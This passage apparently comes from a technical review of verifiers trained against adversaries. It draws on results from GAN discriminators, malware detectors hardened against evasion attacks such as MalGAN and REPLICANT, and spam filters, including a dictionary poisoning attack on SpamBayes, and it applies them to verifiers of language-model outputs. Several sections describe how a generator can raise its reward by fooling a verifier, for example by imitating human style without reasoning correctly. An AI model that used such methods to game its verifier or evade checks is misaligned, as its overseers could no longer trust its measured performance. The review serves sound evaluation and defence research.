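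For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of 400 images were enough to find duplicates. That suggests the generator could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. Another design, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests a million faces. A Stacked GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects and animals, needed batches ranging from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for birds and ships. A batch size of 50 implies about 2,500 distinct images, fewer than the 6,000 in each class of the dataset. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

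Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the DCGAN's discriminator and found that the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off. This fits the theory, although they call it a crude first test. The birthday method can underestimate variety, because a single image that makes up 10% of the output would produce duplicates in a batch of 20 even if the rest were extremely varied. On bedroom photographs, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and the result was inconclusive.

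Like a GAN discriminator, a verifier for language models usually judges one output at a time. Even an accurately measured false positive rate would not show whether a generator had settled on a few acceptable answers, so variety has to be measured separately.

### Overfitting that appears only on held-out images

Two finite samples of images will almost surely have no image in common, even if they come from the same distribution. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that a discriminator can therefore separate the samples perfectly by memorising them. If the samples come from the same distribution, this gives a J of 1 on the training data when the true J is 0.

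Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, observed this kind of overfitting when they trained StyleGAN2, a GAN for realistic images, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from a pre-trained classifier, with lower values being better. Every run began the same way, but at some point quality stopped improving and then got worse, and this happened earlier with smaller training sets.

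The discriminator meanwhile became more and more confident. Its scores for training photographs and generated images moved apart, which looks like progress. But its accuracy on photographs held out from training fell, and it began to score them like generated images. Karras and colleagues express this as

r_v = (training average − held-out average) / (training average − generated average),

where each average is the discriminator's mean output for that group of images, on a scale where positive values mean "real". If the averages were 3 for training photographs, −1 for held-out ones and −3 for generated images, r_v would be 4/6, or 0.67. A value of 0 means no overfitting, while 1 means that the discriminator treats unseen photographs exactly like fakes.

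An overfitted discriminator has a low FNR on the real images it trained on and a high FNR on new ones. Any estimate of the TPR from known positives, as in positive-unlabelled learning, must therefore use positives that the verifier has not trained on.

As a remedy, Karras and colleagues apply random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to every image before it reaches the discriminator. They strengthen these changes when a second measure, r_t, gets too high. This measure is the average sign of the discriminator's output on training photographs, which equals 2 × TPR − 1, so their target of 0.6 keeps the TPR on those photographs near 0.8. Training then converged at every dataset size they tried, but with only 2,000 photographs, image quality began to decline once the changes became strong.

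Computing r_t requires no held-out images, but choosing its target value required an outside measure, FID. Karras and colleagues compared FID at different targets and picked 0.6. The right value for another kind of verifier could be quite different.

### Discriminators that forget earlier fakes

A discriminator normally trains only on the generator's latest images. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed that it can lose the ability to recognise older ones as fake. In their simplest experiment, the real data formed eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all its points in one small region, and the discriminator learned to give that region a low score. When the generator moved elsewhere, the discriminator's scores changed with it. By iteration 3,500, the discriminator classified the fakes from iteration 3,000 as real.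 The generator could then return to earlier regions, and it kept moving around the circle without settling.

Thanh-Tung and Tran took a real image, added increasing amounts of one random pattern, and plotted the discriminator's score. A good discriminator would score the original highest. On handwritten digits at iteration 100,000, a small network's score fell steadily as they moved in one direction along the pattern. At iteration 200,000 it rose in the same direction, so the network had forgotten what it learned earlier. A convolutional network forgot less on celebrity faces, but on CIFAR-10 it could not distinguish real images from noisy versions.

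Experiments, mostly on small networks, showed that GAN discriminators can forget how to detect earlier fakes, but did not measure how often this happens. Two likely causes are that each update uses only current fakes, and that the features that expose those fakes may not expose earlier ones. Penalties that smooth the discriminator's output and optimisers with momentum both reduced the forgetting. Another solution is to keep the old outputs, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they trained each new verifier on solutions from every earlier round. A low false positive rate on the current generator's outputs does not guarantee a low rate on earlier outputs, which would need a separate test on stored outputs.

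### Reusing the discriminator as a filter

Developers usually discard the discriminator after training. In theory this loses nothing, because at the ideal end of training the discriminator would output one half for every input. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* that trained discriminators do not behave this way, perhaps because recognising a flaw is easier than learning not to produce it. They therefore used the discriminator to select among the finished generator's images.

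Rejection sampling with a discriminator relies on the formula for an ideal discriminator D*, which implies that D* / (1 − D*) equals p_data / p_g, the ratio of an image's probability in the real data to its probability under the generator. Suppose that half of all real images show cats and half show dogs, while the generator produces 80% cats. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for cats and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for dogs. Rejection sampling accepts each image with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio, so it keeps every dog and a quarter of the cats. Out of 100 generated images, 20 cats and 20 dogs remain, which matches the even split in the data. A threshold of one half would reject every cat, because the ideal score for cats is 0.38. That threshold maximises J, but it is the wrong choice if the aim is to reproduce the data.

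Real discriminators only approximate the ideal one, and nobody knows the largest ratio. Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 generated images. Applied strictly, the rule gave 98.9% of images an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000, so they added an adjustable constant to accept more. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, filtering raised the Inception Score of their best generator from 62.36 to 76.08 and improved its FID from 14.79 to 13.57. The Inception Score uses a pre-trained classifier to measure whether images are recognisable and cover many categories.

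Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, object that the added constant changes the target, so that even a perfect discriminator would no longer reproduce the data. Their alternative does not need the largest ratio. It draws a long series of images, often 640, and keeps one as the current choice. Each new image replaces the current one with probability

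min(1, odds of the new image / odds of the current image),

where the odds are D / (1 − D). With a perfect discriminator and a long enough series, the final choice follows the data distribution.

This method requires accurate probabilities, not just good separation of real from generated images. Suppose a discriminator squares the correct odds in the example, giving 0.39 for cats and 6.25 for dogs. It ranks all images in the same order and makes the same decisions at a threshold of one half, so its J is unchanged. But the selected images would be 20% cats and 80% dogs, reversing the generator's error instead of correcting it.

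Turner and colleagues therefore calibrate the discriminator. They hold out some real images, for example 10% of the training set, and combine them with an equal number of generated images. They then fit a simple regression to estimate how often images with a given score are real. The real images must be held out because a discriminator gives too high a score to those it trained on, as Karras and colleagues later showed. The table gives Inception Scores for a DCGAN.

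| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | 2.33 |
| Rejection sampling | 2.98 | 2.51 |
| Rejection sampling, calibrated | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 3.11 | 2.68 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, calibrated | 3.38 | 3.11 |

Calibration helped in every comparison. On CelebA, adding calibration to rejection sampling improved the score more than switching to the new algorithm did. However, that score is based on recognising many categories, so it is an odd measure for a dataset of faces.

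Turner and colleagues test calibration by comparing the number of real images in a held-out set with the sum of the discriminator's probabilities that each image is real. If 500 of 1,000 images are real but the discriminator gives each a probability of 0.6, the probabilities sum to 600. The difference is about 6.5 standard deviations, well over their limit of 2. This test can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the discriminator gives 500 images a probability of 0.99 when 80% of them are real, and another 500 a probability of 0.01 when 20% are real. The probabilities sum to 500, the correct total, although the discriminator is badly overconfident about both groups.

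Filtering does not always help. *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that both methods rely heavily on a near-optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee. For text, *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) trained a discriminator on the outputs of a fixed generator and kept only the samples it scored highly. This filtering did not improve the trade-off between quality and diversity, even with the best discriminator from 100 configurations.

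### Discriminators and detectors on other generators' images

A discriminator learns from one generator, and what it learns may not carry over to another's images. Azadi and colleagues cite work by Olsson and colleagues, who used trained discriminators to rate the skill of other generators, much as chess players are rated. Some of the training evidently does carry over, but a relative rating does not show what share of a new generator's images the discriminator would accept.

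Detectors trained separately, after the generator is finished, give clearer evidence about error rates. *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection* (2021) reports that a detector may separate real images from a new GAN's images well with the right threshold, but that this threshold varies greatly from one GAN to another. One real image and one fake can be enough to estimate it. In use, though, the GAN that made an image is unknown, so the right threshold is unknown too. At any fixed threshold, the FPR will depend on the generator.

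*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) trained detectors on images from one GAN and tested them on images from other generators, including diffusion models, which generate images differently. The best detectors used features from CLIP, a network not trained to tell real images from fakes. On unseen diffusion and autoregressive models, they beat the best earlier detector, a network trained for the task, by about 19 points of average precision. Training a verifier's features on one generator may therefore make it worse at judging the output of others, as with the verifiers that learned a generator's "tell".

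### Origin and correctness

A discriminator is trained to classify outputs by origin, not correctness, but under favourable conditions the two classifications agree. Suppose a discriminator is trained to distinguish human solutions to mathematics problems from a generator's, all the human solutions are correct, and the generator's correct solutions are indistinguishable from them. The ideal discriminator then gives every wrong solution a score of 0, because only the generator produces them. If a share c of the generator's solutions is correct, each correct solution gets a score of 1/(1 + c), which is above one half until all the generator's solutions are correct. A threshold of one half therefore separates correct solutions from wrong ones without error.

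Mistakes in the demonstrations change this. If, for example, 10% of the human solutions are wrong and look just like the generator's wrong solutions, the ideal scores depend on how accurate the generator is.

| Generator's share correct | Score for a correct solution | Score for a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

While the generator is weak, the discriminator favours correct solutions. Once the generator is as accurate as the people, the discriminator can no longer help it improve. If the generator became more accurate still, wrong solutions would be a sign of human work, and the discriminator would reward them. Its J for correctness would be −1, even though it would be as good as possible at telling human solutions from generated ones.

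Differences in style are probably a more common problem. If a model lays out its correct solutions in a way that no person would, an ideal discriminator rejects them all, so its false negative rate for correctness is 1. The generator can then increase its reward by imitating human style without improving its reasoning.

### Demonstrations as a source of reward

Several recent methods train language models with a discriminator of this kind. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 to train a model to imitate an expert by fooling a discriminator. According to a review in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Ye and colleagues used the approach to copy a proprietary model's abilities using only its text output. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to train a model to reason in subjects where answers can't be checked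 automatically. A single model acts as both generator and critic, and the critic entirely replaces a verifier.

*Right in the Right Way* says the generator in that second method performs strongly, so rewards based on origin can work. But the generator's performance is only indirect evidence about the critic, whose error rates in judging correctness remain unknown.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that labeling all expert solutions positive and all model solutions negative encourages the critic to learn style instead of the quality of reasoning. It therefore also labels a model solution positive if its final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are model solutions with a different answer and expert solutions into which the researchers inserted errors. Both classes now contain text by the model and by the expert,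 so the critic can no longer rely on authorship.

These labels are still imperfect because, as the paper acknowledges, agreement on the answer can miss faulty reasoning and penalise a partly right solution. The paper calls its method verifier-free, but the experts' answers serve as an answer key. A developer who has them could hold some back and use them to measure the critic's FPR and FNR for final answers directly.

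*Right in the Right Way* rewards correctness and closeness to human demonstrations separately. A correctness check supplies one part of the reward, and a discriminator that trains against the current generator supplies the other. Liu and colleagues (2026), whom it cites as the closest earlier work, also combine a discriminator with a correctness reward, but their discriminator judges whether each reasoning step is sound. Mistakes about whether a human wrote a solution are less serious in the first design, since they mainly affect how human a solution looks. In the second, the discriminator again judges correctness, and a check of the final answer would not reveal how many unsound steps it accepts.

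## What malware detectors trained against evasion showed

Malware detectors judge whether a program is harmful, which is what their users want to know, while GAN discriminators judge where an image came from. Here the detector is the verifier and the attacker is the generator. The detection rate is the share of harmful programs caught, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless programs blocked, and J is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

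Few of these systems use full adversarial self-play. In some, an attacker model trains against a detector that stays fixed until the researchers retrain it. In others, the detector learns from files made to evade its current version, but the attacker is a search procedure that does not learn. The closest to self-play is a 2026 system that trains a new attacker in every round.

### MalGAN and the last attacker

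Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, introduced MalGAN, a generator that learns from a detector's classifications without access to the detector's inner workings. They used data from 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and described each program by which of 160 system functions it used. The table shows results for one detector, a random forest, through an attack and two rounds of retraining.

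| Stage | Detection rate on test malware |
|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95.4% |
| After the attack | 0.2% |
| After retraining the detector on the evasive samples | 100% |
| After retraining the attacker | 0% |

The attack worked almost as well when the detector and MalGAN had trained on different programs, with detection falling from 95.0% to 0.8%. When five kinds of detector were combined by vote, detection fell from 95.6% to 0%. Hu and Tan repeated the two retraining steps ten times, with the same result each time. The attacker needed at most one pass through its data to recover.

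The last two rows describe the same detector. It missed 0% of attacks from the attacker it had trained on and 100% from that attacker's next version. Testing on held-out malware did not reveal the problem, because the old attacker had modified those samples too. An error rate measured only against the last attacker is therefore a poor guide to the error rate against the next one, so the frozen-verifier test lets the attacker keep training.

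Hu and Tan do not report false alarms, so even the 100% detection rate is hard to interpret, since a detector that blocked every program would also reach 100%, with a J of 0. They also modified lists of features without building the corresponding programs, so the experiment does not show that every evasive sample could exist as working malware.

### Attacks used in training and other attacks

In adversarial training, an attack procedure searches for a version of each malicious file that the current detector is likely to miss, and the detector then trains on that version with the label "malicious". Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared five such procedures on Windows programs in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*. They trained one detector with each procedure, plus one on unmodified files, and tested all six on 3,800 harmless and 3,800 malicious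 programs. They then ran every attack against every detector.

| Attack used in training | False alarms | Missed, unmodified malware | Missed, same attack | Missed, worst other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 8.1% | – | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 9.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 11.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 9.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 99.5% |
| Grosse and colleagues' method | 4.3% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 69.3% |

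The six detectors have nearly the same J on unmodified files, between 0.82 and 0.84. Under the worst attack, J ranges from 0.53 for the rFGSM detector to about −0.09 for the dFGSM and BCA detectors. Testing each detector only against the attack it was trained on would have hidden most of this difference.

The most robust detector, trained with rFGSM, also had the highest false alarm rate, 3.6 percentage points above that of the detector trained on unmodified files. Some of its robustness may therefore come from flagging all files more readily, whether malicious or not. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the random step in rFGSM produced more varied training data. Over the course of training, the rFGSM detector was given about four times as many distinct malicious samples as the detector trained on unmodified files. The BCA detector was given hardly any more than the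 latter, and it resisted almost no attacks except BCA.

Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), made the comparison fairer by setting each detector's threshold so that 0.1% of harmless test files triggered a false alarm. With that rate fixed, the accuracy lost to adversarial training appears as a lower detection rate on unmodified malware. Their detectors read a program's raw bytes, and the attacks changed real files in ways meant to keep the programs working. Two of the attacks, Disp and IPR, alter a program's code, and the third, Kreuk, adds data to the file.

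| Attack used in training | Detection, unmodified malware | Disp success | IPR success | Kreuk success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Disp | 95% | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| IPR | 95% | 81% | 10% | 83% |
| Kreuk | 90% | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| All three | 91% | 14% | 13% | 21% |

Training against one attack gave some protection against others, but unevenly. Training on Disp almost halved the success of IPR, while training on IPR barely affected Disp. Training on all three attacks gave good protection against each but lowered detection by about five percentage points. When Lucas and colleagues tested this detector on malware modified in ways not used in training, it caught 49%, compared with 23% for the original detector. Its 51% miss rate was still far above the 13% to 21% measured on familiar attacks. All these attack results come from the same 100 malicious files.

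The experiments also support the main argument for adversarial training, that examples generated to fool the verifier are better training data than random ones. The Disp attack still succeeded 78% of the time against a detector that Lucas and colleagues trained on random Disp changes, but only 13% of the time against one trained on changes chosen to fool it. Training on much weaker versions of Disp, limited to ten passes over each file, still cut the success of 200-pass attacks to about 10%.

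Training against stronger attacks sometimes made the detector worse. When the Kreuk attack could add more data to each training file, the detector caught only 17% of unmodified malware, down from 96%. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% then required such a strict threshold for raising an alarm that the attack succeeded 94% of the time, more often than against the original detector. Training meant to make a verifier more robust can therefore make it less robust, and only a test that measures both error rates would show why.

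Adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary performance this much. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested detectors of malicious software packages at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24% on disguised packages. Adversarial training greatly improved robustness without reducing performance on the ordinary test set.

Testing detectors on the attacks used to train them still inflates results. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a later detector, EXE-scanner, reported an improvement from 91% to over 97% detection because it was tested on the same attacks it was trained on.

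### Fifteen rounds against a learning attacker

The strongest recent evidence comes from *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which hardened seven Android malware detectors over 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the current detector. They then added the evasive samples from that whole training run to the detector's data and retrained it. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with APG, an older attack that searches for the best changes to each program separately.

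After 15 rounds, they attacked every detector with both methods. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the seven detectors.

| Attacker used in training | REPLICANT attack | APG attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learning attacker gave better protection, even against APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, as Al-Dujaili and colleagues did. APG tends to repeat a few successful changes, while an attacker that is still learning tries many. Results varied widely around the averages, and one detector hardened with REPLICANT still missed 51% of APG's attacks. The tests used only malware that every detector caught before it was modified, so the overall rate of missed attacks would be higher.

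The number of new evasive samples depended on how much training the attacker received. When the researchers doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, it kept finding new samples through all 15 rounds. With a fixed amount of training per round, new samples almost disappeared after five rounds, which could make the detector look secure.

Robustness also depended on which program modifications the attacker could use. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors over fifteen rounds of training, using only half of the available modifications. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time, so the training gave little protection against new modifications.

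Adversarial training moderately reduced performance on ordinary apps in the first month of testing, lowering the average F1 score from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years, the average was slightly higher with adversarial training (29.5%) than without it (26.7%), perhaps because the evasive samples resembled some later malware. F1 combines false alarms and missed attacks, so these figures do not show which became more common.

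Those low three-year scores show why detectors need regular retraining, but retraining can undo earlier hardening. When the researchers updated hardened detectors each month with 400 newly labelled ordinary apps, average attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training each month kept it at 0.6%, with almost the same F1 as ordinary monthly retraining. That rate would probably be higher against attackers that adapt, because the attackers in this test stayed fixed, and detectors hardened in the same way missed 9.9% of attacks when the attacker could train against them. *More Is Never Less* (2026) tests more strictly by attacking each month's detector separately, because any update may change its robustness.

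### How test design hides errors

Even without an attacker, a badly designed test can make a detector look much better than it is. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (*TESSERACT*, 2018) retested two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Their F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83 in standard cross-validation, which mixes the years at random, but fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when the detectors were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested only on later ones.

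Randomly splitting apps between training and test sets lets a detector train on malware newer than some of the malware it is tested on. Malicious apps come in families of similar programs, so a detector trained on one member can often recognise the rest. In real use, it must also classify apps from families that did not exist when it was trained. If the harmless and malicious apps were collected from different periods, the detector may also learn to recognise an app's age, for instance from its use of newer system functions, much as a discriminator may learn an author's style instead of correctness.

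Unrealistic class ratios cause a different problem. Pendlebury and colleagues estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malicious, but one of MaMaDroid's published tests used 86% malware. They trained MaMaDroid on two mixtures of apps from 2014 and tested each version on two mixtures of later apps. They raised the share of malware in the test by removing harmless apps at random, which should leave both error rates unchanged. We can therefore calculate each version's approximate error rates, shown in the last two columns, from its two F1 scores.

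| Malware in training | F1, 10% malware in test | F1, 90% malware in test | Implied detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 | about 20% | under 1% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 | about 97% | about 50% |

The version that scored 0.96 blocked about half of all harmless apps, but the test contained so few of them that the false alarms hardly affected its score. On the realistic mixture, the two versions score almost the same, although one misses most malware and the other raises a huge number of false alarms. A user could not tell from the F1 score alone which version they had.

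Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test: all training samples must be older than the test samples, harmless and malicious samples must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that performance may vary over time even with retraining, so following these rules once is not enough.

### When almost every alarm is false

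Even accurately measured error rates can mislead if malicious files are rare. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious files with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million files, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless files, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100.

In a test with equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. J is 0.98 in both cases. Overlooking this difference is called the base-rate fallacy. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the level Lucas and colleagues used, would make about one alarm in 11 real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01%.

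A verifier of model outputs has the same problem when correct outputs are rare, as they may be on tasks far beyond the generator's ability. A test on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions would not reveal this problem.

### From malware to model outputs

The most transferable finding is that a missed-attack rate holds only for a particular combination of detector, attacker and available modifications. The same is true of a language-model verifier's false positive rate. Timing also matters in self-play, because a test that includes outputs from generator versions the verifier has already trained on is likely to make the false positive rate look too low.

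Unlike most developers of language-model verifiers, malware researchers know that every evasive sample is harmful without inspecting it. Their labels come from outside the adversarial training, usually from a large set of antivirus programs, and an attack that preserves a malicious program's behaviour also preserves its label. When a language model changes a wrong solution to make it more convincing, the new solution may be correct, so someone has to check it. The antivirus labels are still imperfect. Lucas and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. This leaves out the doubtful cases, on which a detector would probably make more errors.

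The need for labelled files still limits detectors that require frequent updates. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) used 500 labelled files from the new period because, with fewer, the threshold needed for a low false alarm rate made the detector unusable.

Malware attackers must also keep the program working, a restriction that language models do not face. In most of these experiments, the attackers could only add to a program or rearrange it. A language model can rewrite its whole answer, so a verifier has many more possible deceptions to resist. In McFadden and colleagues' experiment, a much smaller increase in the attacker's freedom than that caused the jump from 8.7% to 91.3%.

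That freedom can also help, because a language model can satisfy the verifier by giving a correct answer, whereas a malware writer has no use for a harmless program. But it makes false negatives, the correct answers that the verifier rejects, harder to measure. Developers of harmless software have no reason to change their programs to fool a detector, so researchers can estimate false alarms from ordinary files. In self-play, the same changing generator produces both the correct and the wrong outputs, so the false negative rate can also change from round to round.

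## What spam filters and detectors of machine-written text showed

Spam filtering is closer to self-play than malware detection is, because a spammer can reword a message almost at will. Many filters also retrain on the mail they receive, so spammers write part of the filters' training data. The filter is the verifier, the spammer is the generator, and a false alarm is a legitimate email that the filter blocks.

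### Filters that plan for the spammer's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They started from naive Bayes, a filter that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer in their model knows these scores. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add innocent-looking words. Each added word lowers the spammer's utility by 1, and a delivered message raises it by 20. The spammer's best reply is to add the fewest words that bring the total below the threshold, as long as about 20 are enough.

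The improved filter works backwards from this reply. For each incoming message x′, it calculates

P(x′ from the spammer) = sum of P(x) over every spam message x that the best reply turns into x′,

where P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a set of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the results below, a false alarm counts ten times as much as a missed spam message.

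| Filter | What the spammer does | Missed spam | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Improved filter | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Improved filter | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The improved filter recovered everything that naive Bayes lost to added words and most of what it lost to synonyms. But the improved filter used the spammer's exact costs, and Dalvi and colleagues left imprecise costs to future work.

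Dalvi and colleagues' formula suggests that a verifier built for the best possible attacker can fail against a careless one. Their model assumes that a spammer disguises a message whenever the cost is low enough. If naive Bayes would block a message that the spammer could have disguised, the formula gives that message zero probability of being spam, and the improved filter lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues credit this effect for the drop in false alarms. However, under the assumed costs, the spammer could have disguised all 387 messages that naive Bayes had caught. If the true cost of adding words was too high, or the spammer didn't bother, those messages would arrive unchanged, and a filter that followed the formula strictly would miss nearly all of them.

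The model also assumes that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they gave efficient methods for an attacker to learn enough about a simple filter to evade it.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The spammer added innocent-looking words, which became common in spam, so the retrained filter scored them as suspicious. The spammer then dropped those words, they became rare in spam again, and the next filter scored them as innocent. GAN discriminators similarly lost the ability to detect earlier fakes.

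### Committing to a filter first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) uses a game in which the spam filter moves first. The filter commits to a weight for each word, and the sender then sees the weights and changes the emails to lower their scores. The sender is penalised more for larger changes, by an amount that depends on a parameter ρ. The filter chooses its weights to minimise its errors after the sender has made these changes.

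In the version with the simplest cost function for the sender, the reply lowers every email's score by the same amount:

κ = (sum of the squared weights) / ρ.

An ordinary support vector machine filter is trained to score spam at least 1 above the threshold and legitimate mail at least 1 below it. The game changes these margins to 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail. For example, if the squared weights sum to 2 and ρ is 4, κ is 0.5, so spam must score at least 1.5 above the threshold.

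The formula also shows that if ρ is set far too high, κ is close to zero and the filter is just an ordinary one. If ρ is too low, the filter allows for more disguise than spammers use and would probably block more legitimate mail. Brückner and Scheffer did not deliberately test wrong values. They chose ρ by cross-validation on old emails, so it may not suit later spammers.

They did test a wrong assumption about the spammer's aims. One version of the filter assumed that the sender wanted to cause as many errors as possible, while another, with a logistic cost function, assumed that the sender only wanted to get mail delivered. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest emails in each of four collections and tested it on later mail, split into 20 periods per collection. The collections held between 75,000 and 170,000 emails, and the longest covered seven years. The table shows the number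 of periods in which the logistic version had a significantly higher or lower F1 score.

| Compared with | Logistic version better | Logistic version worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Version that assumes a purely hostile sender | 48 | 9 |
| Version in which both sides move at once | 16 | 14 |

The version that assumed a purely hostile sender still beat the ordinary filters more often than it lost to them, so even a partly wrong model of the spammer helped. The last row compares the logistic version with a filter that plays a Nash equilibrium strategy, which assumes that the filter and the spammer move simultaneously. The two did about equally well, but Brückner and Scheffer warn that the Nash filter can do arbitrarily badly if the spammer departs from the equilibrium.

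The gains were small on a collection that covered only three months. On the collection where Brückner and Scheffer varied the amount of training data, the advantage shrank as the data grew. The later spam was real, but its senders were reacting to the filters in use at the time, not the ones being tested. The experiment therefore shows that planning for change helps a filter stay accurate for longer, but not that the filter can withstand an attacker who targets it.

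### Lost mail and missed spam

As the malware tests showed, F1 scores don't reveal which kind of error a filter makes. The spam evaluations at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards agency NIST, reported separate error rates for legitimate mail and spam. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) explains that a filter can easily reduce either error by increasing the other, and that most people consider losing legitimate mail more serious. In the 2007 evaluation, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2007), filters received messages in chronological order, and the organisers compared the verdicts with labels that people had decided on.

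Two results from the University of Waterloo show details that a single figure would hide. One comes from NIST's table for tests with partial user feedback, the other from its table for delayed feedback. Both tests used the same 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam messages. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed | Accuracy |
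|---|---|---|---|
| Partial feedback | 138 (0.55%) | 882 (1.76%) | 98.6% |
| Delayed feedback | 160 (0.63%) | 59 (0.12%) | 99.7% |

In the second test, accuracy was higher and the filter missed 823 fewer spam messages, but it lost 22 more legitimate emails. The second result is therefore worse if losing one legitimate email is more than about 37 times as bad as letting one spam message through. Dalvi and colleagues used ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the second result is worse at the two larger ones. TREC also published a combined score, which averages the two error rates on a log-odds scale. This score improved from 0.98% to 0.27%, so, like accuracy, it doesn't show that the filter lost more legitimate emails.

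Self-play involves the same trade-off, but in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, false positives, which correspond to missed spam, did more harm than false negatives.

### Poisoning a filter with correctly labelled spam

Dalvi and colleagues assume in their games that the spammer cannot alter the filter's original training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2008 paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learns from labelled mail, to make it block legitimate email until its users stopped using it.

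The attacker sends messages that contain a whole dictionary. They are spam, so the user or the system labels them correctly, and SpamBayes then learns that ordinary words occur in spam. Before smoothing, its score for a word is

score = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that does. A score near 1 suggests spam. Suppose a training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam messages, and a supplier's name appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0. After 101 dictionary messages that include the name, s is 101/5,101, or about 0.020, while h is still 0.004. The score jumps to 0.83, and an email from the supplier now looks suspicious.

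SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of its 10,000-message training set. The most effective practical version of the attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, because they included slang and misspellings that a standard dictionary lacks. The attack messages made up a much larger share of the text than of the message count. At 2% of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

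The attack had only a marginal effect on how SpamBayes classified spam, so a developer who tracked only missed spam would have seen almost nothing wrong. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a milder experiment from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. In two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

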